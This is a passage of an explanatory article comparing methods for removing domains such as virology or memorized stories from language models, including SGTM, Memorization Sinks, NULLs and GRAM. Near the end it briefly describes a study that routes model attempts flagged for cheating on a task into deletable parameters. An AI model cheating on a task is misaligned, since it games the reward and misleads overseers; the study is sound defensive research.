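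Several things could explain the lost capability. Three quarters of the English text ran with the designated neurons and attention head switched on, so the model could come to rely on them before ablation removed them. Those parameters also changed with every Spanish batch while most of the shared ones stayed fixed, so the English predictions may have had to keep readjusting. The Spanish text also altered the embeddings, and the ablated network is slightly smaller than the filtered one. The experiment doesn't measure how much each contributed.

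Shilov and colleagues varied the share of Spanish that the classifier caught and the share of English that it wrongly marked as Spanish. SGTM had a higher English loss than filtering in most combinations, but the gap shrank as the labels became less accurate. A likely reason is that filtering discards every English story that the classifier mislabels, while SGTM still trains on those stories, although only the designated parameters and the embeddings learn from them.

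### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment was more realistic. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and labelled each article with the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Articles labelled as biology were the target domain. A random 10% of the others counted as confidently general, and the remaining 90% as uncertain. The researchers didn't add labelling errors, because the real labels already contained many. For example, an article about a disease or a river can contain a lot of biology without being labelled as biology.

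Averaged over three runs, the loss on general topics (culture, geography, history and society) after ablation was slightly higher than that of the all-data baseline. The gap was considerably larger for subjects close to biology. Repeating the experiment with military topics as the target produced the same pattern.

They also trained several other versions of routing on the same biology task, with the same number of designated neurons and heads. This is the best available comparison of places to put the mask. In the table below, the filtered model was trained without biology articles.

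| Version | What it blocks on biology text | General loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient routing | Gradients passing back through shared neurons and heads, in some layers | About the filtered model's loss after 20% of training |
| Shared units switched off | The shared units' contribution to the prediction | Higher than the filtered model's, but less so than with the original method |
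| SGTM | All updates to shared parameters | Slightly higher than the all-data baseline's |
| SGTM with output weights free | Updates to shared parameters, except weights that write out of neurons and heads | Lower than SGTM's |
| SGTM with output weights and attention free | Updates to the weights leading into shared neurons | Lower than SGTM's |

The original method's general loss only matched what the filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training, while SGTM came much closer to the filtered model's final loss. SGTM moved the mask from activations to parameters and also extended it to every layer. Masking more layers should by itself make the shared parameters harder to train, so the move from activations to parameters probably accounts for most of the improvement.

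The last two rows show that performance on general text improves when biology articles can update more of the network. But for a given general loss, both versions removed less biology knowledge than either SGTM or filtering did, which is why Shilov and colleagues didn't choose them.

### Where the 6% comes from

The four ordinary models behind the scaling curve of Shilov and colleagues each trained on 20 tokens of Wikipedia per parameter. They estimated the compute C for each model as 6 × parameters × tokens, which makes the largest run about 56 times as expensive as the smallest. For general topics, the curve has the form

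ℓ = a × C^(−b)

where ℓ is the loss, and a and b are constants. (Biology and the neighbouring subjects got curves of their own.) At the loss of the ablated SGTM model, the curve gives about 6% less compute than the baseline had used.

The 6% is approximate, and the paper gives the same result as 5% in some places. If b were 0.1 and the loss about 3, which are invented but plausible values, the gap between 5% and 6% would correspond to a loss difference of only 0.003. The percentage is also sensitive to the slope of the fit, which has just four points, from models that shared a learning rate although the best rate usually depends on a model's size.

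Another test in the same paper provides a rough check. Shilov and colleagues tested whether SGTM resists relearning biology only because it is a weaker model overall. To make the comparison fair, they picked a checkpoint from each filtered model with about the same general loss as the final SGTM model. The model trained without biology reached that loss at step 8,500 of 9,689, or 88% of the run. The strictly filtered model, which was also trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science, reached it at step 8,000, or 83%.

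The fitted curve implies similar numbers. It gives the earlier ratio of 0.85 for the model trained without biology and about 0.82 for the strictly filtered model, which it puts 15% ahead of the baseline. The close agreement is reassuring because the numbers read off the training runs don't depend on the fit.

### Masked gradients or zeroed parameters?

During training, SGTM blocks biology text from updating the shared parameters and zeroes the designated parameters for some of the general text. Ablation after training may do further damage. The 6% figure includes the effects of all three steps.

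The first part can explain roughly 4 of the 6 percentage points at most. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, and the shared parameters learned nothing from the articles labelled as biology. If a model learns as much about culture and history from a biology article as from an average one, this is like training on 3.7% less text, which would account for about 4 points. It probably learns less about those topics from biology articles, so at least 2 points would need another explanation, but the uncertainty in the fit could easily be that large.

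The versions of SGTM with looser masks give more direct evidence, because they kept the same number of designated neurons and heads and changed only which gradients the mask blocked. General loss fell when the mask blocked fewer gradients, so blocking accounts for some of the lost capability. The comparison can't show the full effect of blocking, because even the loosest version still blocked some updates.

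Shilov and colleagues also tried an even looser version of the method and measured the model before ablation. They quadrupled the designated neurons in each layer to 256, let biology text update the embeddings and the output weights of the MLPs, and zeroed the designated parameters on a larger share of general text. The complete model was then about 1% better than the all-data baseline on general knowledge, and its penalty on biology was 30%, compared with 85% in the standard configuration. So routing doesn't have to make the complete model worse at general text. But this version changed three settings at once, and its results can't be compared directly with the 6%, which was measured after ablation.

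The effect of the zeroing is harder to predict because it could raise or lower the loss. Training on general articles with the designated parameters at zero trains a slightly smaller network, and the shared parameters have to work both with and without the designated neurons, which should raise the loss somewhat. But it also prepares the model for ablation. Without the zeroing, the loss on general articles might be lower before ablation and higher afterwards, in which case the zeroing reduces the 6%.

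One measurement suggests that general text makes little use of SGTM's designated neurons, in which case deleting them should do little harm. Shilov and colleagues turned off all masks in the bilingual model and measured how much English and Spanish text would change each set of parameters, relative to the parameters' size. English mainly changed the shared parameters. However, the team measured only the size of the changes, and noted that the direction probably matters too.

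Separating the causes properly would take four models: one with both interventions, one with neither, and one with each intervention alone, all tested before and after ablation. Roland and colleagues come closer to this because their method has a separate setting for each intervention, and they measured the trade-offs for both. They found that running modules on too many general batches could make the model worse at both general text and the target domains, which they attributed to interference from modules unrelated to the text.

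In their design, then, keeping the designated neurons off for most general text seems to sacrifice less capability. That may not hold for SGTM, because the neurons it zeroes are part of the original network and general text could otherwise have used them. The modules in their design are added to an already full-sized network, so switching them off takes nothing away from it.

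## Why does a strict split of neurons hurt?

SGTM stops labelled biology text from training the shared parameters, but text with uncertain labels still trains the whole network. A strict split is more restrictive because each neuron learns from only one kind of text. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested such a split and found that it made a model worse at general text even when no neurons were removed.

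Language models can learn to recite text that appears many times in their training data, which causes privacy and copyright problems. The researchers wanted to remove these memorized passages rather than knowledge of a subject, so they treated repeated stories as the target domain and all other stories as general data.

Their model had 344 million parameters and an architecture like GPT-2 Medium's. It was trained on about 16 million tokens of simple children's stories, with 20,000 stories shown once and another 100 shown 128 times each. In every MLP, the repeated stories updated only the "memorization" neurons, and the other stories updated only the remaining neurons. The researchers tried the same learning rates and weight decays for this model as for a standard one, as well as three sizes of split, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

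The split model learned more slowly, and its loss on unseen stories ended up "significantly worse" than the standard model's. Ghosal and colleagues plot the gap without stating its size, so we can't calculate a precise compute ratio. Deleting the memorization neurons raised the loss further, and this increase grew as training went on.

This was a hard test for a split because the repeated stories made up 39% of story presentations (12,800 of 32,800) and were the same kind of story as the rest. Almost everything they could teach, apart from their exact wording, was useful general knowledge. Virology papers, by contrast, contain much more that a general model can do without. The masking may also have added to the damage. Ghosal and colleagues say they generally followed the implementation of Cloud and colleagues, which blocks gradients at the neurons' outputs during the backward pass. If they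 did the same, earlier layers received distorted gradients.

### What the general neurons miss

A simplified model shows how withholding text can hurt. Suppose the network has to learn one number, such as how much more likely "said" becomes after a closing quotation mark. Each example gives the true value plus an independent error with a variance of 1. The average of n examples has a variance of 1/n, so with 1,000 examples the variance is 0.001.

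Now suppose that 20% of the examples come from the target domain and can't update the shared parameters. Those parameters then average 800 examples instead of 1,000, so the variance rises by 25%, from 1/1,000 to 1/800. In general, withholding a fraction f of the examples multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − f), so withholding 1% raises it by about 1%. Near the best value, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to this variance rises by the same percentage.

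If we consider only this model, routing 20% of the text, as Cloud and colleagues did, should hurt far more than routing about 1%, as Roland and colleagues did in their dual-use experiment.

Real text violates several of the calculation's assumptions. Examples aren't independent, and a feature that is common in the target domain loses disproportionately many of them. The calculation also assumes that the designated neurons contribute nothing to general predictions.

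The variance calculation doesn't fit the experiment with repeated stories well. Only 100 of the 20,100 different stories were repeated, so the split withheld 0.5% of the distinct examples from the general neurons, which should have made almost no difference. A more likely explanation is that the model had very little training for its size, about 0.05 tokens per parameter compared with 20 in the scaling runs of Shilov and colleagues. A model at that stage can still learn general skills from a story it has seen before, and the split withheld 39% of the story presentations from the general neurons. Consistent with this, a standard model trained with the repeated stories predicted unseen stories better than one trained without them.

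Roland and colleagues describe a related weakness in DEMix, an older design that gives each domain its own module without a shared core. A module for a rare domain has to learn basic language from that domain's small amount of text. The researchers left DEMix out of their main comparison because it did poorly when some domains had much less data than others.

### What ablation takes away

General knowledge can also end up in the designated neurons, where ablation deletes it. Suppose the correct score for a word is 1 in both general and target text. The model predicts a + b, where a comes from the general neurons and b from the designated ones. Both values start at 0, and both sets of neurons stay switched on during training. General examples, 80% of the total, update only a, and target examples update only b.

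Every update closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between a + b and 1. With the examples well mixed, a ends near 0.8 and b near 0.2. The complete model is exactly right on this feature, but its score drops to about 0.8 after ablation. Longer training wouldn't have moved the missing 0.2 into the general neurons, because once a + b reaches 1 there is no error left to learn from. If the developer had switched b off for general examples, a would have had to reach 1 alone.

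This example assumes that the two groups of neurons are interchangeable, whereas the variance example assumes that the designated neurons don't help with general text. A real network is somewhere in between, so it can lose some performance during training and more at ablation.

The general neurons may also learn to correct the designated ones. Suppose a memorization neuron that has learned a repeated story adds 0.5 to the score of a wrong word in other stories. The general neurons learn to subtract 0.5. Ablating the memorization neuron removes the +0.5 but leaves the −0.5, so the word's score is then 0.5 too low.

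Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation and prove that it happens in a simplified linear network with two layers, of which only the second one learns. The memorization neurons train on one target example, and the general neurons then take N steps on other examples. After ablation, the network's output for an input x differs from that of a network that never saw the target example by at least

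Nγ(1 − γ)^N × c² × ‖x‖

Here γ is the learning rate, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, and c is the smallest dot product between any two examples, which the proof assumes is positive. With γ = 0.01, this minimum grows until N is about 100 and then shrinks toward zero, so it guarantees very little after a long run.

The calculation behind the bound is more informative than the bound itself. If each example is the number 1, the general neurons cancel a fraction 1 − (1 − γ)^N of the memorization neurons' output after N steps. With γ = 0.01, that is 63% after 100 steps and 99% after 500. The cancellation keeps growing toward 100%, which is consistent with the growing ablation damage in the real model.

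Ordinary training doesn't produce a clean separation either. Ghosal and colleagues used two existing methods to find and delete the neurons responsible for memorized text in standard models, comparing repeated stories with stories that had random strings of tokens attached. Removing natural stories damaged general performance more than removing the random strings. A plausible reason is that a network can store a natural story by slightly adjusting features it already uses for language. The researchers prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent is biased toward this kind of reuse because it needs smaller weights than separate storage.

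### Neurons that every document trains

Their remedy is to train a common set of neurons on every document, including the repeated stories, and to add extra neurons, called sinks, that switch on only for some documents. They don't mask any gradients, but a sink is not trained while it is off.

In the children's stories experiment, 70% of the neurons in each MLP were shared and 30% formed the pool of sinks. A given story always activated the same 30% of the pool. Each MLP had 4,096 neurons, so about 2,870 were shared and 1,230 were sinks, of which about 370 were active for any one story. The researchers deleted all the sinks before testing the model.

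Different stories have to share some sinks because giving each one its own set would make the network grow with the dataset (*Memorization Sinks* project page, 2025).

Memorized text should collect in the sinks because other documents disturb them less often, though nothing in this design forces it there. In the experiment, about 255 other stories came between two appearances of a repeated story. Using invented numbers, suppose each appearance adds 1 to the score of the story's next word in the shared neurons and another 1 in its sinks, and every other story that uses the same neurons subtracts 0.003.

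The shared neurons are active for all 255 stories, so they lose about 77% of the gain and keep 23%. The sinks are active for only 30% of those stories, so they lose 23% and keep 77%. Over many appearances of a story, its exact wording builds up mainly in the sinks. Once the sinks predict the story well, its loss is small, and training does little to make the shared neurons memorize it. General features don't fade like this, because other stories keep reinforcing them.

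Several tests support this account. When a single story appeared every 40 steps, a standard model repeatedly learned and partly forgot it, while the model with sinks showed smaller swings. Isolation broke down when each story activated 70% of the pool, as expected if interference matters. Isolation also got much worse when half the repetitions activated the wrong sinks, though the method still worked when only 10% did.

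With the sinks deleted, the model had about the same loss on unseen stories as the standard model, and a lower loss than one trained without the repeated stories. The remedy therefore recovered most or all of the performance lost to the strict split. It did not remove the repeated stories completely, because some of the memorized text had leaked into the shared neurons. The model's loss on them rose from almost zero to only about 66% of the loss in a model that hadn't memorized them.

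Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a large general dataset, and 5,000 children's stories were repeated to give them more weight. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on unseen ones, and the model kept the benefit of the repetition. But the comparison focused on children's stories, so a small drop in performance on the other text could have gone unnoticed.

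### Six million removable articles

In 2026 the same three researchers applied the idea to Wikipedia with a method called NULLs (natively unlearnable LLMs). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million articles and treated each article as a separate source that a developer might want to remove. The model has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article activates 100 of the sinks.

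If the sinks are spread evenly, each one is active for about 75,000 articles, or 1.25% of them, compared with 30% in the earlier experiment. Two randomly chosen articles share only 1.25 sinks on average. With the invented numbers above, other documents would take away less than 0.01 of each gain in the sinks.

When in use, the model uses the sinks of the article that best matches the input. To remove an article, the developer disables its sinks, and the model then uses those of the next closest article. Facts that also appear in other articles mostly survive.

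The researchers used the truth ratio to test how much the model could learn. On facts that appear in only one article, NULLs and a standard transformer of the same size had similar average ratios, so storing these facts in sinks doesn't seem to reduce how many the model can learn, provided each article gets enough sinks. In a smaller experiment on a quarter of Wikipedia, the average ratio was about 1 with 50 active sinks per article, which means the model barely favoured the correct answers. The ratio rose to about 5.8 with 250 active sinks per article and a proportionally larger pool of sinks.

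In these smaller tests, the researchers switched on the correct article's sinks, which gives the model a hint about which article is relevant. If they did the same in the comparison with the standard transformer, NULLs had some help that an ordinary user's question might not provide.

They also compared the two models on four multiple-choice benchmarks of science questions and everyday reasoning:

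| Benchmark | NULLs | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.428 ± 0.009 | 0.434 ± 0.010 |
| Winogrande | 0.530 ± 0.014 | 0.510 ± 0.015 |
| PIQA | 0.643 ± 0.011 | 0.645 ± 0.010 |
| SciQ | 0.639 ± 0.016 | 0.631 ± 0.015 |
| Average | 0.560 ± 0.013 | 0.555 ± 0.013 |

The researchers call the standard model "parameter-matched", which normally means that both models have the same total number of parameters. This equalizes memory but not computation, because NULLs uses only 600 of its 8,500 MLP neurons (7%) on any one input, while a standard transformer uses all of its neurons. If the match is on total parameters, NULLs reached the same scores with far fewer active neurons, so the comparison doesn't favor NULLs.

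However, the scores are too noisy to rule out a modest loss. Winogrande offers two answers per question, so guessing would score 0.50, and neither model did much better than that. Winogrande also accounts for the whole difference in the averages, since both models average 0.570 without it.

The ± values are close to the error expected from the limited number of questions alone, so they probably leave out differences between training runs. Winogrande's usual test, for example, has 1,267 questions, which gives an error of 0.014. The ±0.013 beside each average appears to be the mean of the four errors above it. If those errors are independent, the error is about 0.006 for each average and about 0.009 for the difference between the two models.

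The 95% range for that difference then runs from NULL being 1.3 percentage points worse to 2.3 points better. Both models answered the same questions, which should narrow the range, but variation between training runs would widen it.

Based on the earlier worked example, a 6% compute penalty like the one Shilov and colleagues measured for SGTM would probably lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. These benchmarks could detect severe damage from NULLs, but probably not a loss that small.

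### From documents to domains

A single article's details fade from the shared neurons because few other articles repeat them. But a fact about viruses may appear in thousands of papers, which reinforce it much as they reinforce grammar. If all those papers train the shared neurons, those neurons could store the fact. Giving the whole domain one set of sinks would help, since text from other domains would rarely change them, but every virology paper would still train the shared neurons.

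The NULLs researchers tested one larger source, the seven Harry Potter books. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of the books and general web text, and gave the books a single set of sinks. With those sinks disabled, the model predicted the books about as well as a model that had never seen them, and relearned them at about the same rate during fine-tuning. This result is encouraging, but seven novels with their own characters and invented words are probably easier to isolate than a science that shares much of its vocabulary with medicine and chemistry.

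Roland and colleagues are more cautious about what the shared parameters may learn. Depending on the experiment, they let only 30% or 50% of target-domain batches update these parameters, hoping to isolate the domain better than NULLs would.

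## What does a shared core with removable modules cost?

Roland and colleagues' method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), uses one network for all text and adds a small module for each domain that a developer may want to remove. On general text, their models performed as if they had been trained with about 4% to 6% less compute than the all-data baseline, and 2% to 3% less than filtered models. These losses are small enough that chance could explain much of them, and some of the rest comes from avoidable training choices.

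### What happens to each batch

GRAM leaves the attention heads and embeddings as they are and widens the MLP in every block. The ordinary neurons form the core, which is always on. Next to them sit four groups of extra neurons, one per target domain. The widened layer computes

output(x) = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x)

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is a switch set to 1 to use a module or 0 to remove it.

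On a general batch, the core makes the prediction, sometimes with one randomly chosen module switched on, and the optimizer updates the core. On a virology batch, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The optimizer updates the module on every virology batch, but updates the core on only a random subset of them.

The core and the modules each have their own optimizer. After each batch, the training program runs only the optimizers of the parts that should learn from that batch.

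Three settings control how strict the separation is. Auxiliary spread is the fraction of target-domain batches that also update the core. Core robustness is the fraction of general batches that run with a random module on. The auxiliary factor multiplies the share of training that goes to target-domain text, so a factor of 3 triples that share.

The 800-million-parameter model had a spread of 0.5 and a robustness of 0.2. About 3% of its training text came from the target domains, so about 970 of every 1,000 batches were general. The core handled 776 of those alone and 194 with a randomly chosen module, which was the virology module about 48 times. Only seven or eight batches contained virology, so the virology module helped predict general text more than six times as often as it helped predict virology.

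### Children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on SimpleStories, about 2 million short stories that a language model wrote on 48 labelled topics. They made four topics removable: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. These are the first four alphabetically, so the researchers did not select topics that looked easy to separate. The other 44 topics served as general data.

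The researchers compared a 26-million-parameter GRAM model with five filtered models. They trained one filtered model on the general topics alone and each of the other four on the general topics plus one removable topic. They then switched GRAM's modules on and off to match each filtered model and averaged the results.

On general stories, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.938, compared with 0.961 for filtering. On the topics it was meant to keep, its ratio was 0.952, compared with 0.962 for filtering. On the removed topics, its ratio was 0.766 and the filtered models' was 0.780, so GRAM predicted those stories about as badly as models that were never trained on them.

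On general stories, GRAM came closest to the filtered models with every module off, which is the version a developer would release to the public. That version scored 0.940, and the matching filtered model scored 0.946. Filtered models that also trained on a removable topic did better, scoring between 0.952 and 0.976, while GRAM stayed between 0.934 and 0.939 whichever module was on. A likely reason is that a filtered model can use what it learns from stories about aliens, for example, to predict other stories. Switching on GRAM's alien module doesn't change what the core has learned.

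The ablated model's prose also degraded less than that of Cloud and colleagues' story model. Roland and colleagues gave their models the start of a story in which a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, GRAM's continuation included a small glowing alien. With the module deleted, Samuel "looked out his window and saw tiny robots working in the fields". The filtered model, trained without text about aliens, also produced a robot. These are single samples, but they are consistent with the measured losses.

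The always-active core seems to matter a lot. DEMix, the older design without one, scored only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the kept topics. The researchers attribute this to each module having too little text to learn basic language from. That makes sense for the rare topics but is less convincing for general stories, which made up most of the data, so another problem with their DEMix model may also have lowered its scores.

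### Dual-use text

The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and about 16 billion tokens of general text. It also used about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. The Lisp code stands in for specialist programming, such as work on a company's internal software. The table gives compute ratios averaged over the same kinds of configuration as before, with 90% intervals from three training runs.

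| Test text | GRAM | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.959 ± 0.042 | 0.992 ± 0.047 |
| Kept domains | 0.965 ± 0.024 | 0.824 ± 0.085 |
| Removed domains | 0.543 ± 0.007 | 0.530 ± 0.009 |
| Removed domains after brief fine-tuning | 0.630 ± 0.021 | 0.578 ± 0.012 |

GRAM's general ratio is 0.033 lower than filtering's. If the runs are independent, the 90% interval for the difference extends from GRAM being about 8 points worse to 1 point better, so this experiment alone can't establish that GRAM is worse than filtering on general text. But GRAM also scored slightly lower at all seven model sizes tested, which would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good. The evidence best supports a real loss of two or three points.

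AE Studio (2026), the lead researchers' employer, was less careful in a press release, claiming that everything else the model can do "stays intact". The measured ratio of 0.959 means a loss of about 4% of the baseline's training compute, and the interval barely includes zero loss.

On the kept domains, GRAM appears to beat filtering by 0.965 to 0.824. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four domains, since training on one may help with another. But they also gave GRAM three or four times the normal amount of target-domain text, to make up for a batching problem that affected both methods. A filtered model trained with the same extra text might close much of the gap.

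GRAM's clearest disadvantage is in the last row. After brief fine-tuning on a removed domain, it recovered to 0.630, while the filtered models reached 0.578, and the intervals don't overlap. Some of the removed knowledge had probably leaked into the core, as expected when half of the target-domain batches update the core.

### How much should the core learn from target text?

Roland and colleagues used the story model to test partial blocking, varying the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 while holding core robustness at 0.5.

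| Test text | Spread of 0 | Spread of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Kept topics | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Removed topics | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Removed topics after brief fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Letting the core learn from every batch improved general performance by 7 points, but it raised performance on the removed topics by 20 points. After a little fine-tuning, the model was almost as good at those topics as the baseline, so deleting the modules had achieved very little.

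The 7-point difference is about what one would expect. If the topics are equally common, the four removable ones make up a twelfth of the stories. With a spread of 0, the core learns nothing from about one batch in twelve, or 8% of its training.

Strict blocking reduces performance on the kept topics even more, by 16 points. A module is small and works on what the core passes to it. If the core has never learned from stories about aliens, the alien module has to make up for that as well as store the details of the topic. A developer who wants the lab's version to be good at virology therefore has a stronger reason to loosen the blocking than one who cares only about general text.

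The sweep also helps to separate the causes of GRAM's loss on general text. With a spread of 1, the method blocks no gradients to the core, yet the general ratio was still only 0.97, so the 3% loss must have other causes. The core was narrower than the baseline's MLP in this experiment, random modules interfered with half of the general batches, and some of the loss may be chance. At the spread of 0.3 used in the main story experiment, the ratio was 0.938, so blocked gradients account for only about half of the total 6% loss, a rough estimate given the uncertainty of about three points.

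A lower ratio on removed topics isn't always better. Filtered models, which never saw those topics, still scored 0.78 on them because general stories teach much of what is needed. GRAM scored 0.69 at a spread of 0, but its general performance had also fallen, so the extra drop probably comes from a core that is weaker overall rather than from more thorough removal. At a spread of 0.3, GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on the removed topics, and blocking more would have reduced general performance for little benefit.

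These numbers come from a dataset with a much larger share of routed text than the dual-use experiment used. In the 800-million-parameter model from that experiment, a spread of 0.5 prevented only about 1.5% of the training text from updating the core. Changing the spread in that model should therefore affect general performance much less, although it could still matter a lot for the kept domains.

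### Why modules sometimes run on general text

The developer switches on a virology module even for a batch about castles because they want the core to work both alone, in the public version, and with a module, in the lab's version.

Suppose the core has learned to give "wall" a score of +2 in the castle sentence from the toy network, which makes its probability 88%. If the virology module has never run on general text, training has not tested its effect on that score. If the module subtracts 0.5, the probability falls to 82% in the lab's version, which includes the module, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.20. The public version, without the module, still gives "wall" 88%.

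If a module runs on every general batch, the core can come to rely on whatever all four modules add. The public version then gets worse when the developer deletes them, as happened with the toy network whose virology neurons stayed on for general text.

Roland and colleagues saw this in the story model when they varied core robustness and held the spread at 0.3. At a robustness of 0, the general ratio was 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At 1, the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79, because the core had never made a prediction alone.

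Raising robustness from 0 to 1 also lowered performance on the kept topics from 1.05 to 0.92, which the researchers attribute to weaker specialization in the modules. Performance on the removed topics fell slightly too, from 0.77 to 0.71. The researchers recommend a robustness between 0.2 and 0.5 and a spread between 0.3 and 0.5.

At a robustness of 0, the public version lost about 2% of the baseline's compute, compared with about 6% at the setting used in the main experiment. Most of the public version's loss in the main experiment therefore came from making the lab's version work well on general text. A developer who only wants to delete the modules before releasing the weights, and never intends to run them, has no reason to accept that extra loss.

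A developer serving a lab could perhaps avoid it as well, by switching on the virology module only for requests about virology. At a robustness of 0, general requests would get the core's ratio of 0.98, and requests about the kept topics would get 1.05. But something would have to sort the requests, and many will mix virology with other subjects. A long conversation about a vaccine trial, for example, might need the module for a few sentences and do better without it for the rest.

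### A loss caused by batching

The 800-million-parameter run used gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several pieces of a batch before each update. Each update used 672 sequences. Eight processors each handled 12 sequences at a time, so an update took seven rounds.

Gradient accumulation is a problem for GRAM because different pieces of a batch should update different parts of the network. If one piece contains virology and the next contains general text with the virology module on, the program adds both gradients to the same total for that module and can't separate them afterward.

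Roland and colleagues tried two solutions. Uniform accumulation gives all the pieces in an update the same kind of text and the same routing. This is simple, but the data then varies greatly between updates, with many updates on general text alone and an occasional one on virology alone. Heterogeneous accumulation mixes kinds of text within an update and keeps the gradients separate by freezing modules.

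To freeze a module for one piece, the program runs it on a detached copy of its weights. The module's output doesn't change, and gradients still pass through it to earlier layers, but its own weights receive no gradient from that piece.

The researchers compared the two solutions in models with 200 million parameters, with one run each and an auxiliary factor of 1. All ratios are relative to the ordinary model with mixed pieces.

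| Model | Text in each update | General | Kept domains | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | One kind | 0.95 | 0.76 | – |
| Ordinary model | Mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| GRAM | One kind | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GRAM | Mixed | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |

In the third row, GRAM falls short by 6% of the compute on general text and 25% on the kept domains. Most of this shortfall comes from the batching, since an ordinary model with the same batching did almost as badly. Routing itself accounts for about one percentage point of the shortfall on general text with either kind of batching. Mixing the pieces raised GRAM's general ratio to 0.99 and its kept-domain ratio to 1.11, without making the removed domains any easier to predict.

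A ratio above 1 on the kept domains is plausible because GRAM, unlike the ordinary model, has extra neurons for each of them. But each row comes from a single run, so the exact figures could easily change by a few points.

Roland and colleagues suspect that uniform accumulation hurts GRAM by diluting each module's training with gradients from general text. Under the batch counts given earlier, a module runs on several times as many general batches as batches from its own domain, so the dilution could be serious. They haven't confirmed this explanation, and it can't be the full explanation, because the ordinary model has no modules and its ratio on the target domains still fell by 0.24 when each update contained one kind of text. The many general updates that follow an occasional all-virology update may erase part of what the model learned from it.

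This finding affects how to interpret the 800-million-parameter results, because GRAM used uniform accumulation there and the baseline did not. The researchers expect the direct effect to be small at that size, since it grows with the number of rounds per update and seven is not many. The extra target-domain text used to compensate may have hurt general performance more than the problem it was meant to fix. It raised those domains' share of training from about 1% to about 3%, which left about 2% less general text because total compute was fixed. That could explain up to two of the four points that GRAM lost to the baseline. The researchers now believe that an auxiliary factor of 1 would be enough with heterogeneous accumulation, and that general performance would then be very slightly higher.

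The story model already used heterogeneous accumulation, so batching can't explain its loss of 6%.

Routing has needed similar corrections in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method that adds two sets of parameters, one to keep and one to delete. When a detector flags unintended behaviour in an attempt, such as cheating on the task, the method uses that attempt to update only the deletable set. Because this halves the total learning signal on average, the researchers double the update to the deletable set.

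They also found a less obvious problem. The training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. Suppose two attempts cheat and score 1, while two honest ones fail and score 0. The average is 0.5, so each honest attempt counts as 0.5 below average. If the mask hides the cheating attempts from the parameters that will be kept, those parameters learn only from attempts marked as worse than average. The researchers found that this made performance less stable after they deleted the other parameters. As with GRAM's batching, a standard training procedure stopped working as intended once different parameters learned from different examples.

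Such problems can be fixed, but finding them takes effort, and some may show up only in larger runs. Roland and colleagues themselves warn that GRAM could be difficult to implement in production and would complicate training considerably.

### Turning a module up gradually

After training, a module doesn't have to be either on or off. Roland and colleagues took the 800-million-parameter model, switched off three of its modules and multiplied the output of the fourth by a number t between 0 and 1:

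output(x) = core(x) + t × module(x)

The module is absent at t = 0 and has its full effect at t = 1. Setting t to 0.5 in the toy network would give "capsid" a probability of 62%, compared with 27% without the virology neurons and 88% with them.

The real modules behaved similarly. As t increased, the compute ratio on the module's own domain rose steadily from its ablated value to about 1 (0.98 for virology), while the ratio on general text stayed close to 1. A developer could therefore give a user partial access to a domain, although the experiment measured only loss and doesn't show which facts or skills return first.

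The unchanged ratio on general text is good evidence that deleting a single module does no further damage. Unlike Cloud and colleagues' virology model, GRAM needed no retraining after ablation, probably because its core had already been trained on general text without the modules.

But this test can't measure what the core lost during training. Every value of t uses the same core, so any damage from blocked gradients, extra target-domain text or interference is present at both t = 0 and t = 1. A core that had lost 20% of its training could produce an equally flat but lower line. Measuring that loss requires a comparison with a separately trained model, as in the earlier table.

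The test also switched on one module at a time, as in training. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four together, the general ratio fell to 0.902 ± 0.030, from 0.960 ± 0.042 with only the virology module on. The virology ratio fell slightly, from 0.985 to 0.948. The researchers describe the capabilities as combining cleanly, which is reasonable for virology, but the loss of about 10% on general text is the largest they report for this model.

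Four modules together can do visible damage even if each one alone seems harmless. When a disturbance to a prediction is small, the loss grows roughly with its square. Suppose one module disturbs the general predictions enough to be equivalent to losing 0.4% of the compute, which would be invisible on a nearly flat line. Four modules with unrelated disturbances would be equivalent to losing about 1.6%, but four that push in the same direction would be equivalent to losing about 6.4%, because the disturbance is four times as large. The measured drop of about six points is closer to the 6.4% case. Training occasionally with several modules on might reduce the drop, and a lab that needs only one domain can avoid it by leaving the other modules off.

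## What happens to skills close to the removed domain?

Removing virology can harm a neighbouring skill such as vaccine design in two ways. The model loses what it could learn only from virology papers, and routing can store knowledge from vaccine papers in the neurons that the developer deletes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an all-data model learns 100 facts that help with designing vaccines. Of these, 60 appear only in vaccine papers, 10 only in virology papers and 30 in both. A filtered model is not trained on the virology papers, so it learns 90. A routed model can lose more than those 10. If its virology neurons are on while it trains on a vaccine paper, and they already predict a fact about viral proteins well, the shared parameters get little training signal for that fact. If this happens to 15 of the 30 facts found in both kinds of paper, ablation leaves the model with 75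 facts, 15 fewer than the filtered model.

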